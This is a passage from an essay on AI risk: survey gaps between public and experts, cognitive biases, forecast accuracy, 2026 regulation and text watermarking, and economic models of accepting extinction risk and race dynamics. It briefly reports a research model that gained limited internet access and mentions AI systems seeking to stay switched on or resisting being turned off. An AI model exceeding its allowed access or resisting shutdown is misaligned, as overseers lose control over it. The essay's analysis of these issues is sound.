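The public in this panel was more pessimistic than the experts about AI overall, but put the probability of a major disaster at only about half the experts' estimate. People panicking about catastrophe would not answer that way. The panel's public may instead expect fewer benefits or give more weight to everyday harms. However, they may be calmer than the national public, since 42 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with only 17 percent of Pew's respondents in 2024.

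### Why disagreement with experts does not prove bias

The public and the experts have different things to gain and lose from AI. In the 2024 Pew survey, 76 percent of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. A translator who expects to lose work and an engineer who expects a promotion could agree on how likely each outcome is and still feel differently about AI.

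Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar split over copyright. They surveyed 76 practitioners who research or build AI and 212 members of the public. Among the practitioners, 31 percent thought companies should be free to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent, compared with only 4 percent of the public. They point to a possible conflict of interest, because easier access to data can help practitioners' careers. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so their percentages may not hold for either group as a whole.

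Experts also disagree among themselves. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. Critics who call the public biased for disagreeing with "the experts" therefore need to specify which experts they mean.

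Experts can be biased too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 AI experts, participants chose the three of 24 kinds of risk that worried them most for the years to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of the lists. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these worries but twentieth when specialists rated severity. One explanation the study offers is that experts may worry more about a risk that is prominent in their minds.

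Experts in building AI don't necessarily know how it might go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training in machine learning, most of them academics. Their beliefs formed two clusters, with one group seeing AI as a tool that its users can control and the other expecting advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

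Field suggests that some doubt about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It could also be that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The links between familiarity and doubt were fairly weak. One term in the survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Knowing the term had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

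The survey also shows that sorting people into alarmists and sceptics is misleading. Of Field's respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

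Public attitudes to AI seem to go with a wider outlook on danger. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 Pew respondents into four groups by their answers about AI, labelling 29.1 percent "Extreme Alarm" and 17.5 percent "Moderate Skeptics". The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it thought local driving hazards such as speeding. This fits the finding by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues that people's beliefs about risk follow their values. Neither finding shows which group judges the risk more accurately.

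### An hour at Harvard

Estimates of extreme risks can also change quickly. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

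Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. Among the 89 people they could match across both polls, the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer the second time, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

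People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, which is too few to show a trend.

The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median answer beforehand was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The results could show the start of an availability cascade, as a critic might argue, or people learning from good arguments, as Soares might. The poll results can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows the right answer. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more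 than anyone else's, although an hour with one speaker is weak grounds for greater certainty, whether or not the speaker is right.

### Biases in both directions

Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that psychology may lead people to fear global disasters too little. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reviewed experiments on judgement and applied them to threats such as human extinction. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, extended that work to AI. The same habit of mind can often push opinion either way:

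| Habit of mind | How it could inflate fear of AI | How it could blunt fear of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by what comes to mind | Films about killer robots are easy to recall | Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe |
| Believing what one hears often | Headlines repeat predictions of doom | Companies repeat that their products are safe |
| Trusting a detailed story | A precise account of an AI takeover sounds likely | A precise account of the safeguards sounds reassuring |

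Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people would pay more to insure against a risk when it was described more specifically. Business students due to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Those offered cover for just the flight home would pay $17.19 on average, while those offered cover for the entire trip, including that flight, would pay $7.44.

People usually overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If a disaster requires seven independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance, the chance that all seven happen is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. A long, detailed story of how AI escapes human control may therefore seem likelier than it is. But if a disaster can happen in seven independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent. The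 first error also often makes people too optimistic about plans. A founder who needs investors, staff and customers tends to overestimate the chance of getting all three, and a company whose safety plan works only if every part works can make the same mistake.

Scope neglect, a weak response to the size of a harm, mostly reduces concern about very large disasters. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people were willing to pay about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who reacts this way may find a disaster that kills millions hardly more worrying than one that kills thousands.

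People also tend to treat events that have never happened as impossible. On flood plains, they often prepare only for floods as bad as the worst they remember. Yudkowsky cites evidence that dams and levees make floods rarer but also encourage people to drop their precautions, so average yearly damage rises. He infers that people may underrate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. This is a reasonable warning against relying on memory, but it doesn't show that any particular unprecedented disaster is likely.

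None of these authors measured how strongly each bias affects opinion about AI, and Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to find out. A Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues provides some evidence on the influence of films. Asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten Americans named chatbots and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do but were also more likely to expect harm from AI, so their pessimism is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity.

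### Forecasts that were too slow

Although nobody can yet check estimates of catastrophe in 2050, many forecasts of AI progress can already be compared with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own March 2025 projection, which extended existing trends in AI capabilities to the end of 2026, also proved too slow.

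In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours.

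AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to point the other way. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The sample is small and unusual, because the predictions were chosen for their prominence. The ledger also gives a forecast that comes true a year late the same mark as one that never comes true. Todd found that company leaders' predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months, so the ledger's method would count many of them as missed.

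Past accuracy gives little reason to trust one group of forecasters over another on risk. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

People who underestimated AI progress have not necessarily underestimated the danger from AI. A more capable model may be a greater hazard without posing a greater risk if its safeguards also improve, and better AI can help defenders as well as attackers. A forecaster can also expect slow progress and still exaggerate the danger at each stage.

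The two errors are connected, however, if a person's estimate of the danger depends on the pace of progress. In the institute's survey of major risks, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures, ignores intermediate rates of progress and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. Their estimate of the overall risk is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. If recent results persuade them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60 percent, their estimate rises to 6.8 percent, even though they still accept the same figures for slow and rapid progress.

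But those figures may need to change. Anyone who predicted that models with today's abilities would cause a disaster should now expect less harm from a given level of ability, because those models have not caused one. Todd's scoring therefore weakens the claim that AI is overhyped but leaves open whether people overrate its dangers.

### What binds developers in December 2026

People who argue about how strict AI policy is often mix laws with promises and proposals. The law with the widest reach is the European Union's AI Act, which applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful models have also had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties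 since August 2026, and under Article 93 it can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. Heavier duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue.

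The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the US government also issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026, which suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive was much harsher than anything SB 53 requires, and it applied to models Anthropic had already released.

The White House accord that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Companies have also held back on their own, though this creates no enforceable obligation either. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described how it stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after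 a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

The strictest ideas are still proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. The law would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Senator Sanders's ban on superintelligent AI is not law either. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes a Congress stuck in partisan gridlock, a president who called insiders' warnings a "HOAX", and Republican governors in Florida and Utah who want state rules anyway.

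Most rules in force for developers of powerful models require them to test, document and report. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 makes them prove that a general-purpose model is safe before they release it. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so if public fear drives AI policy, its effect has been small. In the 2024 Pew survey, both the public and the experts worried more that regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far. These findings are only opinion, and even a light requirement can be wasteful if it is badly aimed.

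### The case against marking AI text

The AI Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Mike Masnick attacked this rule in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), after Anthropic explained how it marks text.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, partly at random. To mark the text, the company uses a secret key to make some choices slightly more likely. If the key favours half of the possible words at each step, ordinary text will contain about 50 percent favoured words, and marked text might contain 60 percent. In a 200-word passage, that means about 100 favoured words if the text is unmarked and 120 if it is marked. An unmarked passage would reach 120 by chance less than once in 300 times. In a 20-word passage, the figures are 10 and 12, and an unmarked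 passage would reach 12 about a quarter of the time. The method therefore needs long texts, and heavy editing can remove the mark.

Masnick argues that the rule addresses a threat that never really materialized. Lawmakers feared deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images of people, but he thinks most of these have been caught. The mark also shows only whether AI was used, not how much. A writer who asked a model to tidy a draft could face the same accusation as one who had it write everything, and Masnick expects people hostile to AI to use the detector to make such accusations.

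Part of this burden comes from Anthropic's decisions. Masnick acknowledges that the EU's code of practice does not require marks on text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked. Anthropic marks such text anyway, and does so worldwide, saying it has no durable way to limit the marks to users in the EU. Masnick doubts this because websites often restrict features by country, but he concedes that separating edited from generated text would be complicated. Narrower compliance might remove much of the burden without any change in the law.

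The lawmakers also aimed to do more than stop deepfakes. In the preamble to the Act, they mention fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and many of its forecasters expected AI-enabled deception to push them higher. These totals include crimes committed without AI, so they do not measure how much harm AI text has done. But fraud is a real problem, and the rule is at least partly a response to it.

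The mark is less likely to do much against fraud. A criminal can avoid it by using a model that leaves no mark or by rewriting the text, while an honest user has no reason to do either. Masnick's objection is strongest on this point, and it would apply even if nobody had exaggerated the danger.

### What would show that a rule is too strict

To show that the marking rule is too strict, a critic would need to know how many fraudulent messages carry a mark, how often anyone checks for one, and how many honest writers the rule has harmed. The critic would also need an alternative, such as marking only images and sound, that prevents about as much harm with fewer drawbacks. Comparing Europe with places that lack the rule would help, but Anthropic decided to mark text everywhere, which removed part of the difference between them.

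Rules against rare disasters are harder to test, because a year without a disaster is likely whether or not the rule works. One can still calculate how much a rule must reduce the risk to justify its cost. Suppose a testing requirement costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. For someone neutral to risk, the requirement is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points ($200 million divided by $100 billion). A critic could argue that the real reduction is smaller because the tests miss the most dangerous behaviour. Incident reports of the kind SB 53 requires could supply evidence, for example by recording how many serious faults tests caught before release and how many were found only afterwards.

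The critic would also have to show what companies would do without the rule. If they would run the same tests anyway, the rule adds little safety but also little cost.

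## When caution about an irreversible loss is reasonable

The break-even calculation for a testing requirement assumed a disaster costing $100 billion and a risk-neutral decision-maker. Human extinction can't be given a dollar cost in this way, and nobody would be left to learn from it. Even an unbiased person who knew the exact odds would have to decide how high a chance of extinction to accept in return for the benefits of AI.

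### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, modeled this decision as the choice of a planner who wants the highest expected utility for everyone. In the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of use brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. The planner chooses how many years to run the AI. If humanity survives, people keep the level of consumption they have reached.

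The utility of a year of life is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or *ū* + ln *c* when γ = 1

Here *c* is consumption, with today's American average set to 1, and death has a utility of 0. The curvature γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. The constant *ū* determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones chose it to match a typical American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption.

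With γ = 1, this is the logarithmic curve that led Anna to refuse the coin toss. It flattens but never stops rising, so a large enough gain in consumption can make up for almost any risk. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With γ = 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*, so a year of life today has a utility of 6. Ten times today's consumption would raise that to 6.9, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. A planner with this curve would rather stay at today's level forever than accept a chance of extinction above one in seven in exchange for unlimited consumption.

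Each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Because the gain is ten times the risk, running the AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. That value starts at six and rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value reaches ten, which takes 40 years and brings the cumulative chance of extinction to 33 percent. With γ = 2, a 57 percent rise in consumption is enough, so the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner accepts a 2 percent chance.

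So someone can be risk-averse in the textbook sense, as Anna is, and still accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. Jones called the figures he used for that risk "completely made up". At 2 percent a year, the ratio falls to five, below the starting value of six, and the planner never switches the AI on with any of the three curves.

### Longer lives

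AI might also cure diseases, so Jones built a second model in which it can halve the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent and so double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The risk of extinction now comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The highest risk worth accepting is:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Unlimited consumption, same lifespan | Unlimited consumption, doubled lifespan |
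|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The ceiling on the value of extra consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life. Suppose AI halved the death rate and changed nothing else. The model discounts the future by 1 percent a year, on top of the initial 1 percent death rate, so a constant yearly utility is worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its amount. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 times. The planner would accept any risk up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, for this gain.

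Jones assumes the doubled lifespan and does not estimate how likely it is. If AI had only an even chance of halving the death rate, the 25 percent would drop to about 14. The first model also omits the growth that would occur without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added this growth and found a weaker case for accepting high risks. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code that calculated how long to pause AI, and the new results favoured a pause in some cases.

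### What to spend on lowering the risk

The planner in these models can only accept or reject the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) instead assumes that AI will arrive anyway and that money can make it safer. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

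In the main example, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even though the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Halving the initial risk reduces the figure to 8.3 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 percent, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

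These sums do not depend on an exaggerated fear of AI, since 1 percent is well below the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also conclude from ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The weak point is that nobody has measured what effect the money would have. A high willingness to pay for safety also doesn't show that any particular rule provides it.

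### Waiting to learn

Delay can be valuable even to a risk-neutral person. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If a step cannot be undone and waiting will bring information about its effects, taking the step now gives up the chance to use that information.

Suppose a new technology would earn 10 in its first year. After that, it has an 80 percent chance of being safe and earning another 100, and a 20 percent chance of being harmful and costing 250. Releasing it now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 250 = 40 on average. If a year of study would show whether it is harmful, waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average, because nobody would release it if it were harmful.

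Waiting makes sense only if both conditions hold. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting only loses the 10 from the first year. If the owner could withdraw a harmful technology without loss after the first year, releasing it at once would be worth 90, and waiting would also be a mistake.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applied this reasoning to a technology that, like AI, can spread through the whole economy. In its model, a risk-neutral planner introduces the technology sector by sector. A disaster may reveal that the technology has harmful uses, and some sectors will then be unable to give it up. The paper suggests that schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that the chatbots harm learning.

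The planner compares the extra output a sector would gain from the technology with the expected loss from getting stuck with it. If the technology adds 30 this year and getting stuck would cost 3,800, a 1 percent chance of getting stuck this year means an expected loss of 38, so the sector should wait. It should adopt the technology once the chance falls below about 0.8 percent. In the model, the chance falls with every year without a disaster. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent belief that a disaster is coming and, if it is, expects it to arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without one, they should lower that belief to 27 percent. Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where harm would be smallest, and speed up later.

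When a technology could do great damage, faster improvement is often a reason to adopt it more slowly. The possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, and high growth in later years makes the benefits lost to a short delay relatively small. Companies, however, will adopt it too fast if they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

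Their model assumes that society learns equally fast regardless of how many people use the technology. But some faults appear only in use, so society may learn more from a small early release than from a ban. Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety if the danger comes from models that don't exist yet. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This is a good argument when a company can pay for the harm, but the threat of damages cannot fully deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than it owns.

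### Unknown odds and the worst case

All these calculations need probabilities. For people who have none they can trust, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a worst-case rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006): choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule would stop people from crossing the road. Gardiner therefore adopted three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

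- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Whether AI meets the first condition is debatable. Forecasters do estimate the probability of catastrophe, but estimates range from a few percent to the 50 percent typical of the audience at Harvard, and a government could reasonably decline to rely on any of them. Whether AI meets the second condition depends on who is choosing. A healthy, comfortable person whose curvature is 2 has little to gain from more wealth, whereas someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure has a great deal to gain. The rule also requires the cautious option to be safe. If stopping one developer would let a more reckless one take the lead, both options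 could end in catastrophe, and the rule would no longer clearly favour stopping.

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that could be catastrophic and whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, governments should give special attention to the worst case, but still consider what the precautions cost and whether they create catastrophic risks of their own. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he also accepted Arrow and Fisher's argument that it can be worth paying to keep options open. Critics who cite him against all precaution about AI therefore leave out the exceptions he made.

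*The Precautionary Principle* (Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues, 2014) takes a harder line, but reserves the precautionary principle for risks of ruin, meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and leave it unable to recover. A small risk of ruin becomes a large one if people take it again and again. At 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and the chance of surviving three centuries is about 5 percent. Average gains per year are then misleading, because the gains end with the first disaster. The paper applies the principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, on the grounds that nuclear accidents are local.

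The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a risk that stays the same every year. If the risk were 1 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total over all time would be only about 2 percent. The argument is therefore strong against running an unsafe technology indefinitely and much weaker against passing through a dangerous period that safety research can shorten. Doing without AI may also be a repeated gamble, if AI could have prevented pandemics or wars that threaten humanity. Calling ruin infinitely bad does not solve the problem, because every option carries at least a tiny chance of ruin and would then be infinitely bad too. The economist Martin Weitzman argued more carefully that extreme losses can dominate a calculation if their probabilities shrink slowly enough as the losses grow.

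### The people who die while others wait

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure the diseases and ageing that cause most of these deaths. Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

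His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching superintelligence then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33 percent.

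The 97 percent depends on treating a year of life a thousand years from now as equal to next year. If people discount future years by 3 percent annually, the limit drops to 44 percent. It also compares launching now with never launching, while most supporters of a pause want to wait until AI is safer. Bostrom therefore calculated how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include the following:

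| Yearly cut in risk | 20% initial risk, no discounting | 20% initial risk, 3% discounting | 50% initial risk, no discounting | 50% initial risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
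| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. During that year, 2.5 percent of people die and lose an 80 percent chance of benefiting from a launch, which is also a loss of about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly balance, so the best wait is short. An early launch is better if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast, because the work is soon done.

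Bostrom expects research to make the most progress once people can study an advanced system directly. In many versions of his model, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it into full use. This is a reason not to stop now, but also a reason to pause late, which developers in a race would find hard to do. He adds that the models do not by themselves justify any policy.

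When the initial risk of extinction is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date without discounting comes when the risk is still about 19 percent. Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction can also be read as the expected share of the population killed. A launch certain to kill 19 percent of people, chosen at random, would therefore score the same as one with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. Hardly any government would approve the first, and the second also risks preventing all future generations. Jones acknowledges that his models treat the two alike, and that counting extinction as worse could lead to more cautious limits.

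In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future people and pays too little attention to what people alive now want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom announced his narrow focus on existing people in his subtitle, so the first objection limits the scope of his results but does not refute them. A survey could test the second objection.

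### When a rival does not wait

Delay could also lead to deaths by changing who builds the technology. Bostrom warns that a pause may push work towards less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, or from civilian companies into the military. A cautious developer that loses its lead in this way has given up the benefits without making anyone safer. Bostrom also warns that a pause may come too early, when there is little to learn, and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

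How long a leading developer can delay is a separate question from how much safety the delay adds. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit without falling more than a year behind schedule, because a rival would catch up in about that time. Safety research has to cut the danger 57-fold before the developer's final model is ready. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to it, and the developer has 30 months. If safety research were only about half as productive, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline. The inputs come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

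*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares a pause by the leader alone with a joint pause, when the follower is six months behind. In the main scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses at the best moment and works on safety, and 6.7 percent if both pause for two years. The leader can pause for a year before the follower overtakes it. If development at full speed would take three years instead of 18 months, the figures are 87, 49 and 26 percent. These percentages depend on an assumed level of danger, so they are not forecasts. Still, the results show that fear of losing the lead is a reason to limit a pause taken alone and to seek an agreement, and need not be a reason to race.

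Developers may race even when they would all be better off waiting. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) argues that once the market is large enough, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, even though reaching it has a negative expected value. *The Suicide Region* (Tan) describes a similar race between states. The theory of investment under uncertainty predicts delay, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically. Tan attributes this to competition to move first. A developer must control the timing to benefit from the value of waiting that Arrow and Fisher described, and a competitor who expects to be overtaken lacks that control. The speed of the race is therefore poor evidence that the participants consider the risk small.

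### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Two people with the same values could draw very different conclusions from the table of waiting times if one thinks safety research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year and the other thinks 10 percent. Their disagreement is about facts, as are the disputes over how soon a rival would catch up, whether a pause would teach researchers anything, and whether AI would lengthen lives or only make people richer. Researchers could narrow some of these disputes before any catastrophe, for instance by recording how often new safety methods remove a known fault and whether the improvement carries over to stronger models.

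No measurement can settle how much weight the future should get, and giving it more weight does not always favour caution. Jones found that with γ = 2, unlimited consumption and unchanged lifespans, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the longer lives of all future generations count for much more. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, argue for accepting almost any sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley reply that a democratic government cannot adopt an argument that would require extreme sacrifices from its citizens.

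The curvature of utility is partly a matter of fact, since economists can estimate it from people's choices. But people differ in how much risk they would accept, and extinction would kill them all. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk for higher living standards than rich people would. Bostrom likewise argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier.

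A company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, unlike a heart patient, who decides only about their own operation. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he does not ask for unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban. But a majority that refused would also be deciding for other people, those who will die before safer AI arrives.

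## The case for deciding by numerical rules

Whoever decides about AI, whether a government or a majority of the world's people, can judge each case individually or apply a rule fixed in advance. The best evidence for rules comes from psychology, where researchers have compared experts' judgments with simple formulas for about a century.

### Clinicians and formulas

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would reoffend if released on parole. He chose 21 factors, such as a man's age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable factor. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, recounts that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

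Burgess also compared his formula's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would stay out of trouble were right 85 and 80 percent of the time for the psychiatrists and 86 percent for the formula. Predictions that he would reoffend were right 30 and 51 percent of the time for the psychiatrists and 51 percent for the formula. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula gave a prediction for everyone.

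In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared predictions made by expert judgement ("clinical" prediction) with predictions made by formulas based on past cases ("statistical" prediction). Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the experts had.

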